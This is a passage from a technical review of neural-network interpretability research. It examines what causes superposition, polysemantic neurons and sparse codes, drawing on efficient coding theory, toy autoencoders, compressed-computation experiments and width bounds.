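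The argument extends to networks that learn from labels. How fast such a network learns a feature depends on both the feature's variance and its correlation with the label. The network doesn't learn a feature that reveals nothing about the label, however common the feature is. To separate the effects of variance and correlation, Benjamin and colleagues trained networks to classify the orientation of gratings, with some orientations more common than others. They added more noise to the labels of common orientations so that the training set contained the same total information about each orientation. The networks still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

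Limited learning may also explain some results that researchers have attributed to noise in the brain. Children's visual acuity improves roughly linearly with age, and one interpretation is that their internal noise falls while their code stays efficient. In a linear network trained on natural images, simulated acuity improved in the same way without any noise.

This is a serious rival explanation for unequal sensitivity, but it doesn't explain superposition, because the linear networks had as many dimensions as their input and features didn't have to share them.

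### Shared neurons by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) argues that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a small autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features, where only one feature is active at a time. Learning strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activity shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature uses a single neuron, usually the one it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start.

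Two given features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time their weights have opposite signs, in which case the ReLU at the output can separate them and both stay. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one loses its place on that neuron. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed fairly closely with it. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons. Widening a layer can therefore distinguish sharing caused by scarcity, which should stop once every feature can have its own dimension, from sharing by chance, which declines only gradually.

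Two features that share a neuron in this way each have a feature dimensionality of 1/2, as do the two features in an antipodal pair in a crowded layer. A value of 1/2 therefore doesn't prove that dimensions were scarce.

Even so, incidental sharing is only a weak challenge to efficient coding. Because the features never occur together, a shared neuron causes no errors and requires no more activity than two separate ones. The two arrangements are therefore equally efficient, and chance determines which one forms. The penalty on activity that drives each feature onto one neuron is also a penalty on energy use, and Lecomte and colleagues name neural noise as another possible cause. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted that sharing would become much rarer if features were often active together. The researchers agreed that their assumption that features never occur together matters,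 but they consider it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do.

Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word. For example, a neuron that activates for both river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank".

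### Sparse activity from noise alone

In their main experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders to reconstruct clean image data from noisy versions, without any penalty on activity. The autoencoders had one hidden layer, typically of 10,000 ReLU neurons. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each input, though every neuron was still active on some inputs. Without noise, the networks generally didn't develop this sparse activity.

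Noise favours neurons that are usually inactive because a ReLU passes on little of it when the input is well below the threshold. If noise of variance s² reaches a neuron's input, the average squared disturbance to its output is s² when the neuron is well above its threshold, half that at the threshold, and only 0.006s² two standard deviations below it. A neuron therefore limits the effect of noise best by staying well below its threshold most of the time and responding strongly to a few distinctive patterns. The trained neurons developed negative biases, as expected from this argument. In networks trained on pixels, many also developed oriented or centre-surround filters like those in the visual system.

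The sparse code persisted after the noise was removed. Bricken and colleagues trained small language models with noise added before each of three layers, then continued training without it. At one noise level, 6%, 2% and 13% of the neurons in the three layers were active, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in models that never had noise. Performance was about the same. A network that runs without noise may therefore have a code that noise shaped earlier in training. But an image network, AlexNet, was about 20 percentage points less accurate on new images when first trained with noise than when trained without it, even after further training on clean images.

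Sparse activity therefore doesn't require a penalty on energy use. Efficient coding theory also includes noise, so this is a problem only for explanations that rely on energy. But the networks without added noise also support the original objection, because any hidden limits in their training were usually not enough to produce the sparse code.

### When overlap helps

Overlap between features can help when the features are correlated, although most of the theory of superposition treats features as independent and overlap as a source of error. Suppose two features always have the same value x and share one dimension, with identical vectors of length 0.71. Reading either feature gives 0.5x from its own contribution and 0.5x from the other's, which adds up to the correct value even though each feature has a dimensionality of only 1/2.

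Sharing a dimension also requires smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two features' vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 if each feature has its own dimension. More generally, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that a linear code that keeps the m strongest components has a total squared length of m, while n features with vectors of length one have a total of n. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between correlated features.

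The researchers tested this by training autoencoders to reproduce which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. In a layer with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

The network barely reconstructed the word "Beatles", for example, when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the output for "Beatles". Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. When related words appeared without it, the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false output.

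Both kinds of overlap can exist in the same layer. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

These results challenge the assumption that features are independent more than they challenge efficient coding itself. Efficient coding for correlated Gaussian signals already keeps the strongest shared components, and overlap between correlated features does the same. But measures such as feature dimensionality treat every overlap as interference, so they can make a real layer look more crowded than it is.

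### How the loss decides whether features share neurons

The networks discussed so far only had to store features. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of compressed computation, in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.083 per feature. Their trained network had a lower loss, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

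Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident in the setup. Braun's network wrote the inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so reading them back mixes a little of every input into every output. The network in effect had to learn

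y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the mixing weights. It could lower its loss by fitting the mixing instead of computing more ReLUs. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and disappeared when M was zero. A network trained with mixing also returned to a loss of 0.083 as soon as Bhagat and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean labels. With sparse inputs, the original network had responded about equally to all 100 features, just as a network that efficiently shared its neurons might. An even spread of features is therefore not enough to establish that a network computes in superposition.

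In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and varied the loss. Each input was active 2% of the time. With squared error, the network computed half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the other half. With every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features.

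In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The combination of neurons identified the feature. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output always switched to the other feature. A network that computed only half of the features had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of this network.

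The power seems to matter because a higher power penalizes small, widespread interference less. Completely missing an active feature of value 1 adds 1 to either loss. Suppose that sharing neurons instead causes an error of 0.1 in each of 98 inactive features. The squared errors add up to 0.98, almost as much as missing the feature, but the fourth powers add up to only 0.0098.

The same code can therefore be efficient for one loss and wasteful for another. Squared error produces superposition in the standard toy model, but that network only has to store the features, and each of its outputs has its own ReLU. Guo and colleagues' formula predicts that storing all 100 features, with two active on average, is best once a layer has about eight dimensions. The formula is only a rough guide for a layer this small, but the network here had 50 neurons and still ignored half of the features when trained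 on squared error.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit published a general result on this difference in 2024. According to Shi and colleagues, it covers certain families of tasks that compute on-or-off outputs from sparse inputs. A fixed-depth network that can be set up for any task in such a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the task's outputs.

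Counting the possible tasks suggests how such a gap can arise. Suppose a network has a million on-or-off inputs and a million outputs, and each output should be on when two particular inputs are both on. There are about 500 billion possible pairs, so specifying the right pair takes 39 bits per output, or 39 million bits in total. If the codes for the inputs and outputs are fixed in advance, the weights between them have to hold this information. At 16 bits per weight, that takes at least 2.4 million weights, or a single square matrix with a width of about 1,560.

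With a billion inputs and outputs, the same argument gives a width of about 61,000, nearly 40 times as much, whereas Vompa's estimate of the width for storing features rises by only 36%. The width for computing grows faster because the weights must contain the rule for every output, while a layer that stores features only has to describe the current input. The count gives only a minimum, and a task with a regular pattern may need far fewer weights because its rule is shorter.

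Sharing neurons for computation also causes interference. A ReLU acts on a neuron's combined input, so two features active together can change each other's results before any decoder can separate them. The next layer then computes with those errors. The fourth-power network limited the errors, including those in inactive features, by making all its outputs smaller than the correct values.

Classical efficient coding considers how well a decoder can reconstruct a signal, but not how many neurons and weights it takes to transform one. Computation can also determine the shape of a code when resources aren't scarce. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network that learned the relative positions of American cities, such as whether one lay north-west of another. The network arranged the cities as on a map, because coordinates make the comparison easy. Each pair of cities appeared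 only once, so the layout couldn't come from some cities appearing together more often than others. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

### A network trained on efficient coding alone

The opposite test is to start with an efficient coding objective and see what kind of network it produces. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) trained an 11-layer image network this way, without labels or backpropagation. Each layer applies fixed filters that detect edges at different orientations, then finds the principal components of the filtered activity and passes on only the strongest. The objective is to keep the most variable features, which corresponds to a code that drops weak components.

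Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later layers to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise these features, Passi and colleagues showed participants a group of images that strongly activated one channel, either positively or negatively. Participants then chose which of two other groups matched it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 87% of the time for the network trained on 10,000 unlabelled images, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for a network trained on a million labelled images.

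Applying principal component analysis to the last layer alone gave only 60%, so the features depended on repeating the procedure through the network. Participants also recognised higher-variance features faster, as the theory would predict if the brain prioritises them, though the rank correlation was modest (0.37).

Passi and colleagues next used the networks to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. With only 1,000 training images, the efficient coding network predicted activity in higher visual areas much better than an untrained one. Training it further on the labels of the same images improved predictions from its later layers, and this combination did better than training on labels alone. With 10,000 images, the two methods did equally well, so efficient coding was most useful when labels were scarce. It also gave the network a good start on recognising objects, since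 accuracy fell only slightly when nearly half of its layers stayed fixed during training on labels. However, accurate classification still required labels.

The fixed edge filters also gave the network part of the answer before training. But the untrained network had the same filters, so they can't explain why it scored lower.

This experiment can't test superposition, because principal component analysis never produces more features than its input has dimensions. This limit is why the first layer had 27 channels instead of the 32 in the design it was based on. The results also can't distinguish efficient coding from the effects of gradient descent in ordinary networks. Principal component analysis selects the most variable features, and Benjamin and colleagues argue that gradient descent learns those features first, so both methods can lead to similar representations for different reasons.
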